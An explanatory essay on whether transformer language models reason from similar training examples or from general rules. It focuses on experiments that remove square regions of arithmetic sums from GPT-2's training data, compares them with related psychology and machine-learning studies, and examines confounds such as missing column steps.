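# Case-based and rule-based reasoning in transformer language models, and how experiments tell them apart

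## What it means to reason from cases or from rules

A language model can reach a correct answer by case-based or rule-based reasoning. It reasons from cases when its answer depends on similar examples in its training data, and from rules when it follows a general procedure that would work just as well without those examples. To answer 42 + 57, a case-based model needs to have seen sums like 41 + 57 and 42 + 58, while a rule-based model only needs to have learned how to add. Both would answer 99, so researchers look for experiments in which the two kinds of model would behave differently.

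A language model is a program that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, single digits or groups of digits) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this with a network of adjustable numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Nearly all current models use a network design called the transformer. To set the weights, a training algorithm runs the network over a large amount of text, compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a few thousand sums. The effects of the training examples are spread across the weights rather than stored in a list the model can consult, and nobody can simply read off which example contributed to which answer.

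Experimenters test what a model has learned by splitting their data into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they withhold until training is over. Accuracy is the share of test questions the model answers correctly.

### Two definitions

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) defines both kinds of reasoning by how a model performs when examples are removed from its training data. The experimenter starts with a question the model answers correctly, removes similar examples from the training set, and trains the model again. If it now fails, it was relying on those examples, and its reasoning was case-based. If it does well however the experimenter divides the data, it is probably reasoning from rules. A single failure is evidence of case-based reasoning, but a model that has succeeded on every split so far might still fail on one that nobody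 has tried.

The definition of rule-based reasoning requires the training set to still contain whatever a learner needs to find the rule. Hu and colleagues require, for example, that every token in the test set also occur in training. This condition is easy to meet, but it isn't sufficient. A training set with no carries could contain all ten digits many times and still not show a learner how to handle 7 + 8. If a model fails after examples are removed from training, the failure is therefore evidence against rule-based reasoning only if someone has spelled out the rule and checked that the remaining examples are enough to teach it.

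Hu and colleagues also warn that they do not mean an algorithm that "really retrieves similar cases from a database". The warning is necessary because an older field of artificial intelligence, also called case-based reasoning, builds programs that do exactly that. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) describe how such a program works in four steps: it retrieves the stored case most similar to the new problem, reuses the old solution, revises it if it fails, and retains the result as a new case. They compare this to a physician who, while treating a patient, remembers another who had the same symptoms two weeks before. The field grew out of Roger Schank's theory of memory, and its first program was CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built in Schank's group at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State.

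CYRUS kept its cases in an indexed memory that a programmer could inspect, but GPT-2, the small 2019 OpenAI model that Hu and colleagues fine-tuned in most of their experiments, has no such memory. Calling GPT-2 case-based means claiming that it would have gotten a given answer wrong if particular examples had been left out of its training.

### 42 + 57, worked twice

Following a rule also requires memorized facts. To add by columns, for example, a person must know some single-digit sums by heart. Hu and colleagues call such facts unit rules, the smallest pieces of knowledge that a procedure requires beforehand. Counting them shows how a rule differs from a collection of cases.

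If two numbers each range from 0 to 99, there are 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible addition problems. A learner that memorizes whole sums needs a separate entry for each problem, such as 42 + 57 = 99. No entry helps with any other problem, so the learner's unit rules are the individual cases.

A learner that adds 42 and 57 by columns starts on the right with 2 + 7 = 9, then moves left to 4 + 5 = 9. Neither column produces a carry, so the answer is 99, and the learner has used two facts. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026), a study of very small language models, writes every such fact in one form, with two digits and an incoming carry as input, and one digit and an outgoing carry as output. There are ten choices for each input digit and two for the incoming carry, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts. These are enough for all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, the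 million sums of two numbers below 1,000, and sums of any longer numbers.

The two learners react so differently to missing data because each of the 200 facts appears in many sums. Even one of the rarest, that 4 + 5 with a carry makes 10, occurs in 45 of the 10,000 sums, because 45 of the 100 possible pairs of final digits produce a carry. If 42 + 57 is removed from the training set, the column learner can still learn the two facts it needs from dozens of other sums, but the memorizer has no other way to learn the answer.

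Hu and colleagues call reasoning rule-based if its set of unit rules is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it, and case-based if covering the set is hard or impossible. Taken literally, this criterion would count a complete lookup table for adding two numbers below 100 as rule-based, because the table's 10,000 sums make a small training set. The criterion rules out lookup tables only when the task has no upper limit, as with addition of numbers of any length, where there are infinitely many sums.

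Even then it draws no sharp line. A learner could add in blocks of two digits, or of three, and carry between blocks:

| What the learner memorizes | Unit rules | Works for |
|---|---|---|
| Single columns, with carry | 200 | any length |
| Two-digit blocks, with carry | 20,000 | any length |
| Three-digit blocks, with carry | 2,000,000 | any length |
| Whole sums | 10,000 | numbers below 100 |

Each of the block methods is a general procedure with a finite stock of facts. Somewhere between 200 and two million facts, "easily" stops being true, and the definition gives no cutoff. Hu and colleagues more or less concede this when they write that more basic unit rules mean less memorization and a more pronounced reliance on rules. Treating the distinction as a matter of degree, as they do here, suits the subject better than a yes-or-no verdict would.

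### Why a random split cannot decide

Researchers usually draw test sets at random. As a control, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a random 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. Accuracy reached 100%, but this does not by itself show that the models had learned to add.

The score rules out pure lookup, because none of the test sums had been in training, but the model could still be relying on neighbouring sums. A sum away from the edge of the table, such as 42 + 57, has eight immediate neighbours, the sums in which neither number differs by more than one. Each has a 70% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that all eight are missing is 0.3 to the eighth power, or about one in 15,000. Nearly every test sum therefore has a close neighbour in training. A learner that has seen 41 + 57 = 98 and 43 + 57 = 100 can average the two answers to get 99 for 42 + 57, without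 any notion of columns or carrying.

The column learner would also get full marks. Every fact it needs occurs in at least 45 sums, so deleting 30% of the sums at random will almost certainly leave examples of each fact. The two hypotheses therefore predict the same score. A larger test set drawn in the same way would not distinguish them, because its items would also have neighbours in the training set.

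A structured split, which removes a whole region or a whole kind of example from the training data, can help tell the two apart. When Hu and colleagues removed a square block of neighbouring sums, accuracy collapsed in the middle of the block. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, a simple program that only reassembled column facts from its training sums was perfect on a random split and failed on structured ones. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) instead uses a task in which the most similar training examples point to the wrong answer.

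### The same problem in people

Psychologists had the same difficulty with human learners. Herzog and Goldwater (2025), in *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, describe an experiment by McDaniel and colleagues in which people learned to predict one number from another. The hidden relation was V-shaped, and all the training values lay near the point of the V. Everyone did well on new values inside the training range. Outside it, only some participants kept following the arms of the V upwards, while the others gave answers no higher than those they had seen in training. Testing people on new values inside the range is like testing a model on a random split, and it could not separate the two groups.

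Theories of how people learn categories had long included both rule-based and case-based accounts. In a rule theory, a person classifies a new animal by a condition, such as "furry and barks, therefore a dog". In an exemplar theory, the person compares it with remembered animals and gives it the label of the most similar one. Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Understanding Similarity*, connect exemplar theories with the case-based programs of artificial intelligence, one of which, PROTOS, used Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory. They also note that Schank's school placed cases and rules on a continuum, while most experimental psychologists were still trying to find out whether people used cases or rules.

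In a companion article, *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) distinguish rules from similarity by how a new item is matched to stored knowledge. A rule applies only if its condition matches completely, and the condition is more abstract than the item. Similarity allows partial matches between descriptions that are equally specific. A "rule" as detailed as the item itself could never apply to anything else, and a system full of such rules is merely a "memory bank". The learner with 10,000 memorized sums is such a system. Hahn and Chater also consider whether any rule could be recast as a similarity judgement by calling two items similar if the rule gives the same output for both, and dissimilar otherwise. They argue that this is no real measure of similarity, because it has no degrees and ignores what the items have in common apart from the rule's output.

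The psychologist Tenenbaum treated rule abstraction and similarity to exemplars as special cases of one Bayesian theory of learning, though he thought the distinction might still be useful for describing how a mind approximates that theory. Herzog and Goldwater cite evidence that people combine rules with remembered examples and switch strategies when one works poorly.

Hahn and Chater use a stricter definition than Hu and colleagues. They call a system rule-based only if a stored rule helps to cause its behaviour, and similarity-based only if it compares new items with stored instances. Newton's laws describe how the planets move, for example, but the planets do not follow rules in this sense. The standard neural networks of the 1990s were neither rule-based nor similarity-based by this definition, because they stored no past inputs and did not match new inputs against anything. Transformers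 adjust their weights by the same basic method, so the same may well be true of them. The definition of Hu and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving out inner representations, but this means that passing their test does not show that a rule is at work inside the model.

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) points out that training data never determine how a learner should treat an unfamiliar item, which depends on the learner's own inductive biases. In a modern network, these biases are hard to identify by inspecting its internals. Psychologists have the same problem with people, so they design experiments in which different biases lead to different behaviour. The paper applies this method to machine learning systems.

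### Whether to call it reasoning

Some researchers object to using the word "reasoning" for what language models do. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, finds that reasoning is usually defined as thinking about something logically and systematically, and argues that language models don't do this. A model has a finite vocabulary and can read only a finite stretch of text, so mathematically it is a Markov kernel, a function that assigns to each stretch of text a probability distribution over the next token. Training moves this function towards the statistics of the data, and no part of the training objective enforces logic. Consistent answers reflect regularities in the data, and Højer would call the process inference. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes a similar objection, using the example of a model that solves a word problem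 in one phrasing but struggles with another, which suggests that it learned the template of the question.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), by contrast, conclude in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* that a system can learn and perform reasoning as a behaviour without fully understanding the concepts involved. They base this on models that solve new problems by writing out intermediate steps, testing them and correcting them. They grant that this reasoning is brittle and differs from human reasoning in important respects.

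The objection that a language model only predicts the next token has little bearing on whether it reasons from cases or from rules. A perfect column adder is a Markov kernel that, for every sum, puts all the probability on the correct next digit. A model that relies on neighbouring sums is also a Markov kernel, so the label doesn't help us predict which model would still add correctly without those neighbours. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) makes the general point about a different experiment, calling the next-token objection "orthogonal" to a behavioural claim. According to the survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers often assess reasoning in language models operationally, by what the models manage to do.

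Højer's own proposal is also something one can measure. Let κ(·|x) be the model's distribution over next tokens after the text x, and let t be a change to the text that preserves its logic, such as turning 42 + 57 into 57 + 42. The model is approximately invariant if

$$V(\kappa(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa(\cdot \mid t(x))) \le \epsilon$$

for every such change, where V is the total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens) and ε is a small number. Hu and colleagues are after an invariance as well, but they hold the question fixed and vary the training data. The two tests can disagree. A model may answer 42 + 57 and 57 + 42 alike simply because it met the neighbours of both, and only a removal would expose that.

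Højer's worry does apply to one piece of wording. Hu and colleagues call case-based reasoning a behaviour but rule-based reasoning a "mechanism", and removing training data can support only the claim about behaviour. If a model stayed accurate on every split, its answers would fit the rules of addition as the planets' motion fits Newton's laws, but someone would still have to look inside the network to learn whether it adds by columns or by some other method.

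## Removing a square of training examples

Leave-Square-Out is the structured split that Hu and colleagues designed for tasks with two numbers. They lay out every pair (a, b) on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other, so addition below 100 fills a grid of 100 by 100 cells. They then choose a centre $(a_k, b_k)$ and a side length $l_k$, and set aside all the pairs in the square around that centre:

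$$T_k = \left\{(a, b) : a_k - \tfrac{l_k}{2} \le a \le a_k + \tfrac{l_k}{2},\quad b_k - \tfrac{l_k}{2} \le b \le b_k + \tfrac{l_k}{2}\right\}$$

These pairs are the test set. All the other pairs, with their answers, are the training set. The researchers fine-tune GPT-2 on the training set for 100 epochs, so the model goes through each of those sums 100 times.

The model then answers each pair ten times at temperature 1. Each token is drawn at random in proportion to the model's own probabilities, so the ten answers can differ. The accuracy for a pair is the share of correct answers. Plotting each accuracy as a colour at (a, b) gives a map of where on the grid the model can add.

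Ten answers give only a rough estimate of the model's accuracy on a single cell. If the model has a one-half probability of answering correctly, it will usually get between two and eight of the ten right. But the square in the main experiment has 441 cells, and chance alone can't produce low accuracy across a whole region of them.

The random 70% split is a control for whether a failure inside the square could come from GPT-2 being bad at the task or having too little data to learn from. GPT-2 scored 100% on that split with only 7,000 training sums, and it still has more than 9,500 with the square removed, so a failure inside the square has to come from which sums are missing.

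### The square around 50 + 50

The square is centred at (50, 50) and has a side of 20, so it contains every pair in which both numbers are between 40 and 60 inclusive. That gives 21 possible values for each number and 21 × 21 = 441 pairs, or 4.4% of the 10,000.

The training sums closest to 50 + 50 are now 39 + 50, 61 + 50, 50 + 39 and 50 + 61, each 11 steps away if a step changes one number by one. Only the 80 pairs along the inside edge of the square still have a training pair right next to them, and the other 361 have none. On the random split, only about one pair in 15,000 had no training pair right next to it.

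Removing the square changes little else. The number 50 still comes first in 79 training sums and second in another 79, and the answer 100 still occurs in 78, such as 39 + 61 and 1 + 99. However, no training sum has 50 in both positions and 100 as the answer.

### Five tasks and their holes

Hu and colleagues ran the experiment on five tasks, each of which takes two numbers:

| Task | Correct answer for (a, b) | Example | Pairs |
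|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | a + b | 42 + 57 → 99 | 10,000 |
| Modular addition | remainder of a + b after division by 113 | 70 + 57 → 14 | 12,769 |
| Base-9 addition | a + b, with all numbers written in base 9 | 46 + 63 → 120 | 10,000 |
| Linear regression | a + 2b + 3 | (42, 57) → 159 | 10,000 |
| Chicken and rabbit | how many of each animal, given a legs and b heads | 26 legs, 10 heads → 3 rabbits, 7 chickens | 5,050 |

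The base-9 example is the same sum, 42 + 57 = 99, written in base 9. In the "linear regression" task, the model only has to learn one fixed formula from examples, although the term usually means fitting a line to data. The chicken and rabbit task is an English word problem, and solving it by rule means solving two simultaneous equations.

GPT-2 reached 100% on the random split of every task. With a square removed, it still did well on test pairs near the square's edge, but its accuracy fell sharply towards the middle, leaving a hole in the map. GPT-2-medium, with 355 million weights to GPT-2's 124 million, showed the same pattern. The researchers moved the square's centre to (56, 56) for modular addition, the middle of a grid that runs from 0 to 112, and give it as (70, 50) for the chicken and rabbit task. The map for that task presumably uses axes other than legs and heads, since 50 animals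 have at least 100 legs.

GPT-2 did well on removed pairs near the edge of the square, where training pairs were close, and badly on those in the middle, where training pairs were far away. One would expect this of a model that relies on similar examples. Both results are needed to rule out pure lookup, which would have failed on all 441 pairs, and a complete procedure, which would have got them all right.

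### Could something else cause the hole?

The line where answers grow from two digits to three, from 99 to 100, runs through the middle of the square around (50, 50), and GPT-2 might have trouble near that line whichever training examples are removed. To check whether position mattered, Hu and colleagues removed three squares with random centres and random sides between 20 and 40. Holes appeared at every position they tried. Three separate squares of side 30 contain 2,883 pairs, about as many as the 3,000 in the random test set, so removing a similar amount of data does a lot of harm in blocks but none when it is scattered.

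The size of the square turned out to matter a great deal. The researchers tried four side lengths for addition:

| Side length | Pairs removed | Steps from the centre to the nearest training pair | Test pairs with a training pair next to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121 | 6 | 33% |
| 20 | 441 | 11 | 18% |
| 30 | 961 | 16 | 12% |
| 40 | 1,681 | 21 | 10% |

With a square of side 10, GPT-2 got every sum right, leaving no hole. Its accuracy fell as the square grew. Varying the square's size is probably the most informative control, because the result at side 10 shows that removing a block of sums does not in itself break the model. GPT-2 also correctly answered the two thirds of pairs in that square that had no immediate neighbour in training, so the "similar" sums it can use evidently include some up to six steps away. GPT-2-medium generally did better on the larger squares but, oddly, worse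 on the smallest one.

To test whether 10,000 sums were too few to learn addition from, the researchers extended the range of both numbers to 200 and then to 500, which made the grid 25 times as large. Holes still appeared. But they also enlarged the square in proportion, to a side of 40 and then 100, so its centre in the largest grid is 51 steps from the nearest training pair, compared with 11 in the original. The experiment shows that extra sums elsewhere do not fill a gap that grows with the grid. It did not test whether GPT-2 would still fail in a 21-by-21 gap after training on a quarter of a million other sums.

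Training time could also have been to blame. A model that trains for too long may start to memorize its data after having learned something more general, and a model that trains too briefly may not have got to the general method yet. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1 to 10 epochs and then with 20, 30 and so on up to 100. After one or two epochs the model could hardly add anywhere on the grid. Once it had learned the training sums, from about the fourth epoch, the hole was there, and it was still there at 100. At no point that they checked could the model add in the middle of the square. (They also found holes in a much longer run with a small transformer, in a setting where such networks are known to learn modular addition suddenly and late.)

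GPT-2 was pretrained on a large amount of web text, and it might have learned to match similar cases there. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-2 from random weights on only base-9 addition. It learned more slowly but reached over 98% accuracy on a random split, and its accuracy still dropped in the middle of the removed square. So pretraining isn't needed for the effect, although larger pretrained models gave less clear-cut results.

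Removing the square also makes the numbers from 40 to 60 about a fifth rarer in training than the others. The researchers repeated some of the remaining sums until all numbers and digits were about equally common, then trained the model again, but the hole remained. They also had the model write out its working before each answer, which changed the shape of the holes but did not remove them.

### Mirror pairs

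A square centred on the diagonal, where a = b, contains the mirror pair (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), and these controls do not isolate that property. Removing the square around (50, 50) removes both 42 + 57 and 57 + 42, so no test sum occurs in training in the other order. In a random split with 70% of the pairs in training, by contrast, a test pair's mirror has a 70% chance of being in training. A model that had learned only that order doesn't matter could then answer most of the test by looking up the mirror.

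Transformers do use training pairs to answer their mirrors, the same two numbers in reverse order. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained small transformers from scratch on modular addition with the same modulus, 113, and a random 20% of the pairs. When the networks had just learned all their training pairs, they correctly answered 28% of the test pairs whose mirror was in training, but only 0.06% of the others. Guessing would have given about 0.9%. The networks can use the mirror easily because they represent a number the same way whether it comes first or second.

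The gap was wider in a smaller version with modulus 61, where the networks trained on a third of the pairs. In eight of ten runs, accuracy on test pairs with a trained mirror reached 90% within 520 weight updates. Accuracy on the other test pairs typically took about 5,400 updates to reach 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then kept both orders of each pair on the same side of the split, so that no test pair had its mirror in training. Training on a third of the pairs as before, the one network they tried did not generalize within 15,000 updates. When they raised the share to 55%, which restored the number of different sums (counting 42 + 57 and 57 + 42 as one), test accuracy began to rise at about the same time as before. They conclude that test pairs with a trained mirror "behave almost like training pairs".

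Some of GPT-2's 100% accuracy on random splits may therefore have come from mirrors. But their absence can't explain the shape of the hole around (50, 50), because pairs near the edge of the square also lost their mirrors, and GPT-2 answered those correctly. The linear regression task also suggests that missing mirrors don't explain the hole. In that task, a pair and its mirror usually have different answers, such as 159 for (42, 57) and 144 for (57, 42), so looking up the mirror wouldn't help. GPT-2 still got 100% on the random split and still had a hole when the square was removed.

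An off-diagonal square would directly test whether a model uses mirrored sums. If the square is centred at (25, 75) with side 20, the test set includes 25 + 75, whose nearest training sums on the grid are again 11 steps away, but 75 + 25 = 100 stays in training. A model that relies only on neighbours on the grid should have the same hole as before, while one that also uses mirrored sums should have none. A hole here would be stronger evidence of narrow, case-based learning than a hole on the diagonal, because the model would be failing on sums whose answers it had already learned in the other order. Success would be weaker evidence of a rule, because the model could have recalled the answer to the mirrored sum.

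Some of the randomly placed squares may well have been off the diagonal, and the holes in them would suggest that GPT-2 made little use of mirrors. But confirming this would require scoring test pairs with a trained mirror separately from those without one, which Hu and colleagues did not do.

A learner that adds by columns can still depend on the order of the digits. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* tests this with a split on which the program that reassembles column facts scored only 9.1%. The program treated 2 + 7 and 7 + 2 as separate facts, and the training sums often contained just one of them. When it could also swap the digits, it scored 100%. The square around (25, 75) would create the same difficulty on a small scale. It removes every sum of a number in the twenties and a number in the seventies, in that order, so 2 + 7 never occurs in the tens column,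 but 7 + 2 does. A column adder that had not learned to swap digits might fail on those 100 sums. Its errors would form a block with edges at 20 and 30 and at 70 and 80, whereas a model that relies on neighbours should get worse towards the middle.

### What follows from a hole

GPT-2 could add numbers in the forties and fifties when 70% of the surrounding sums were in its training data, but not when all of them were missing. Its answers in that region were therefore case-based by Hu and colleagues' definition. But the experiment removes hundreds of sums at once, so it doesn't show which ones an answer depends on. The good scores near the edge of the square suggest that it depends on the closest sums.

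The claim that the model had learned no rule at all is harder to support. The square removes some column steps entirely, such as 4 + 4 with a carry in the tens place, so even a learner that adds by columns might fail on part of it. The model could also have learned a general rule, such as "if one of the numbers goes up by one, so does the answer", but be able to apply it only a few times in a row. If it could apply this rule reliably six times, starting from a training example, it would get everything right in a square of side 10 and fail in the middle of a larger one. Its answers would still depend on nearby training examples, but it would be odd to say that it had learned nothing general about addition.

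The absence of a hole doesn't show that a model uses rules either, because a learner that relies entirely on cases can get the missing sums right by averaging training examples on opposite sides of the square. Averaging works across the whole square as well as between immediate neighbours, because sums change at a constant rate along any straight line on the grid. For example, 39 + 50 = 89 and 61 + 50 = 111 average to 100, the right answer for 50 + 50. Averaging also works for the linear regression task, where (39, 50) gives 142, (61, 50) gives 164, and the average, 153, is correct for (50, 50). If GPT-2 had answered correctly inside the square, it might have done so by averaging examples from either side.

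Modular addition is a better test in this respect. The correct answer at the centre of its square is 56 + 56 = 112, and it drops to 0 if either number goes up by one. The nearest training pairs on either side, (45, 56) and (67, 56), have the answers 101 and 10, which average to 55.5. A model without a hole in this task would therefore have needed something better than averaging. When a larger pretrained model had no obvious hole, Hu and colleagues rightly did not conclude that it was following rules, since the square might not have contained the examples it relied on.

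The paper's general conclusion, that transformers "are performing case-based reasoning" on math problems, is broader than its evidence supports. The evidence is good for GPT-2 on these five tasks, but a hole shows only how one model behaves after training on one set of examples. A transformer that fails on this grid may still learn a general procedure from different data.

### Removing regions in other tasks

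Experimenters can leave out a region wherever they can say how far apart two examples are. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) does this for straight lines. <br>

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* trained a transformer to predict the values of linear functions, f(x) = ax + b, from earlier points in the prompt. In the training data, the inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and the coefficients a and b lie either between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2, which leaves a gap in the values the model sees. The test used f(x) = 1.5x + 1.5, with inputs that moved gradually towards values outside the training data. The model was accurate on familiar intervals but failed abruptly when the inputs entered an unseen region, although the function stayed the same.

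A second test suggests that the size of the new numbers alone did not cause the failure. A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 was tested on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in size, and its accuracy again dropped sharply. This test is harder than Leave-Square-Out because the training inputs all lie on one side of the test region. In Leave-Square-Out, GPT-2 had training sums on all four sides of the square and still failed in the middle.

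In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) removed regions from a space of computer programs. They generated about 7 million short programs, each a formula in one variable x with up to six operations such as +, ×, sin and log. The transformer was given 1,000 inputs with their outputs and had to write a program that reproduced all the outputs. Any program that did so counted as correct, even if it differed from the original.

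Programs have no obvious distance between them, as numbers do, so the researchers used two measures. One compares what programs do, using the shapes of their graphs, and the other compares how they are built, using the fragments that make up their structure. The two measures can disagree. For positive inputs, √(x × x) and x give the same output but have different structures. For each measure, the researchers found the centre of the space and drew a boundary around the 80% of programs nearest to it. They trained a model on programs inside the boundary, then tested it on new programs from inside and on programs from outside. This reverses the layout of Leave-Square-Out, since the missing region surrounds the training data.

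| Distance measured by | Attempts | Solved inside the boundary | Solved outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1 | 18.8% | 13.0% |
| Structure | 10 | 41.6% | 30.5% |
| Behaviour | 1 | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| Behaviour | 10 | 35.9% | 36.6% |

Models were about 30% less likely to solve a program at the first attempt if its structure was unfamiliar, while unfamiliar behaviour made no difference. The gap was wider in larger models. Voigt and colleagues also measured the distance from each test program to its nearest training example. Among kinds of program that were less common in training, this distance was shorter on average for programs the model solved than for those it failed to solve. They take this as a sign that the model works by "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", filling in between training examples.

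The results don't support a claim that strong. GPT-2 went from perfect scores to near-total failure in the middle of the square, whereas this model went from solving about a fifth of the programs to about an eighth. It still wrote correct programs for many problems outside the boundary, so it could build at least some of them without close structural neighbours in training. The model also failed on most programs inside the boundary, so the experiment has no equivalent of the 100% control to show that it could have solved the outer ones with the right examples.

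The outer programs might also just be harder, but a second experiment gives some evidence against this. A model trained on a varied sample from the whole space solved 19.3% of an ordinary test set and 19.5% of one chosen to include more programs with unusual structures. Unusual programs were apparently no harder for this model, which makes it more likely that the 30% drop came from the missing examples.

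The researchers then repeated the boundary experiment with only the shortest program for each function, so that the model could not learn several ways of writing the same thing. They report a 56% drop for unfamiliar structures, compared with 30% before, but the model solved very few programs in either group. At the first attempt, it solved 0.4% of those inside the boundary and 0.2% of those outside, or about four against two in a test set of 1,000. With ten attempts the figures were 3.7% and 1.6%, which are more reliable evidence for the same conclusion.

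If Voigt and colleagues had measured distance only by behaviour, they would have found no drop and might have concluded that the model didn't need similar examples. Leave-Square-Out also depends on how similarity is measured. It treats two sums as similar if their numbers are close, so 49 + 50 and 50 + 50 are neighbours, even though 49 and 50 have no digit in common. This measure worked for GPT-2, because removing such neighbours made it fail. But a model that relied on sums with the same digits, which are scattered across the grid, could keep most of its useful examples when the square was removed.

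## Which calculation steps disappear with the removed examples

Removing a block of sums from the training data can also remove column steps, such as 4 + 4 with a carry, that a rule-based learner would need to work out those sums. This is easiest to see in a version of Leave-Square-Out where Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write out each column step in a scratchpad before answering.

### Triangles instead of a hole

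To add 47 + 48 in the scratchpad, GPT-2 starts with the units. It adds 7 + 8 + 0, where 0 is the incoming carry, then writes down a 5 and a new carry of 1. It then adds 4 + 4 + 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95.

With the square of side 20 around (50, 50) removed, GPT-2's accuracy had a single hole in the middle when the model answered directly. With a scratchpad, the model did much better on the square as a whole, and its errors fell into two triangles where accuracy was almost zero. In the smaller triangle, both numbers are in the forties and their units digits add up to ten or more, as in 47 + 48. The larger triangle contains sums of 100 or more, such as 57 + 58. The long side of each triangle lies along a line where a carry begins.

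Hu and colleagues attribute the triangles to calculation steps missing from training. The sum 47 + 48 needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, and 57 + 58 needs 5 + 5 + 1, but no training sum contains either step. The training sums also never have 4 + 4 in the tens column without a carry, yet GPT-2 answered 42 + 43 correctly. It could have learned that step from the units column of sums such as 14 + 24, where the scratchpad contains the same calculation, 4 + 4 + 0 = 8. The units column never receives a carry, so it has no examples of 4 + 4 + 1.

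They conclude that GPT-2 succeeds when every step has appeared in training and fails otherwise. The larger triangle doesn't quite fit this conclusion. As they describe it, the triangle should include 52 + 53, whose tens step is 5 + 5 + 0. That step gives a 0 and a carry, exactly as the units column of 15 + 25 does. GPT-2 apparently reused 4 + 4 from the units column but not 5 + 5.

Hu and colleagues count the triangles as case-based reasoning, because the models "mechanically recite the seen unit rules" and do not extend them. But a rule-based reasoner that had never seen the unit rule 4 + 4 + 1 would do roughly what GPT-2 did with a scratchpad, combining the steps it knew and failing on sums that needed the missing one.

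### Counting the missing steps

The same objection applies to the original experiment, in which GPT-2 answered directly. The square of side 20 removes every sum in which both numbers are between 40 and 60, so no remaining sum has a 4 or a 5 in both tens places. That eliminates 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 and 5 + 5 from the tens column, each with and without a carry, or eight steps in all. The same count for the other squares gives:

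| Side length | Range removed for both numbers | Tens-column steps lost | Test pairs that need a lost step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 to 55 | 0 | 0 of 121 |
| 20 | 40 to 60 | 8 | 400 of 441 |
| 30 | 35 to 65 | 8 | 400 of 961 |
| 40 | 30 to 70 | 32 | 1,600 of 1,681 |

When the removed square has side 10, where GPT-2 had no hole, every column step still appears in at least 20 training sums. For example, 41 + 49 includes 4 + 4 with a carry. At side 20, where the hole appeared, some column steps are missing from the training sums. Either these missing steps or the greater distance to the nearest training sums could explain the hole.

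A square with a side of 20 removes at least one pair of tens digits from training wherever it is placed, because each side covers 21 consecutive numbers, which always include a complete set of ten with the same tens digit.

Under the definition of rule-based reasoning, failures caused by missing unit rules don't count as evidence against it. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, the program that reassembles column facts scored zero on a split that withheld combinations of tens digits and carries. It scored 70% when it could also swap the two digits. Because that program only adds by columns, a score of zero on such a split is not evidence against column addition.

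A cleaner experiment would use a square with a side of 14, from 43 to 57. Its centre is eight steps from the nearest training sum, compared with six at side 10, but every column step still occurs in training. Another experiment could keep the square of side 20 but put back one sum for each of the eight missing steps. If the model still failed on the rest of the square, missing steps would be a much less likely explanation.

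### Why missing steps are not the whole explanation

Three existing results favour the explanation of Hu and colleagues for GPT-2's direct answers. The first is where GPT-2 fails within the removed square. The sum 41 + 59 needs 4 + 5 with a carry, a step that appears in no column of any training sum. A column adder missing that step would fail on every sum that needs it, however close the training sums were. But 41 + 59 lies near a corner of the square, and GPT-2 generally did well near the edges.

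The results for different side lengths also fit reliance on neighbouring examples better than column-by-column addition. As the square's side grows from 20 to 30, the share of test pairs that need a step missing from training falls from 91% to 42%. A model that adds column by column should therefore do better on the larger square, but GPT-2's accuracy dropped.

The best evidence comes from the larger grids. When both numbers range from 0 to 199, the removed square is 40 numbers wide. Every tens digit occurs in two sets of numbers a hundred apart, such as the 40s and the 140s, and the square is too small to reach both. So no column step disappears from training, wherever the square lies. Yet Hu and colleagues report that holes still appeared as they enlarged the grid.

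Missing steps don't fully explain the scratchpad results either. At side 10, where the training data contains all the steps, GPT-2 did worse with a scratchpad than without one. Small models in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* also failed on three-digit sums after training on every column step.

### The other four tasks

How far the objection reaches depends on the procedure a rule-based learner would use. For the standard square of side 20, the counts are:

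| Task | Assumed procedure | Steps lost | Test pairs affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add by columns | 8 | 400 of 441 |
| Base-9 addition | Add by columns in base 9 | 2 | 81 of 441 |
| Modular addition | Add by columns, subtract 113 if necessary | 2 | 100 of 441 |
| Linear regression | Work out a + 2b + 3 column by column | 16 | 400 of 441 |
| Linear regression | Double b, then add a and 3 | 0 | 0 of 441 |

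In base 9, the numbers from 40 to 60 are written as 44 to 66, so only the fifties are completely covered and only 5 + 5 is lost. The 81 affected pairs lie in the middle of the square, where a model that relies on neighbours should also fail. Separating the two explanations would require checking whether the region of errors has straight edges where the fifties begin and end. The lost steps cannot be counted this way for the chicken and rabbit task, because the published centre of its square does not match a possible number of legs and heads.

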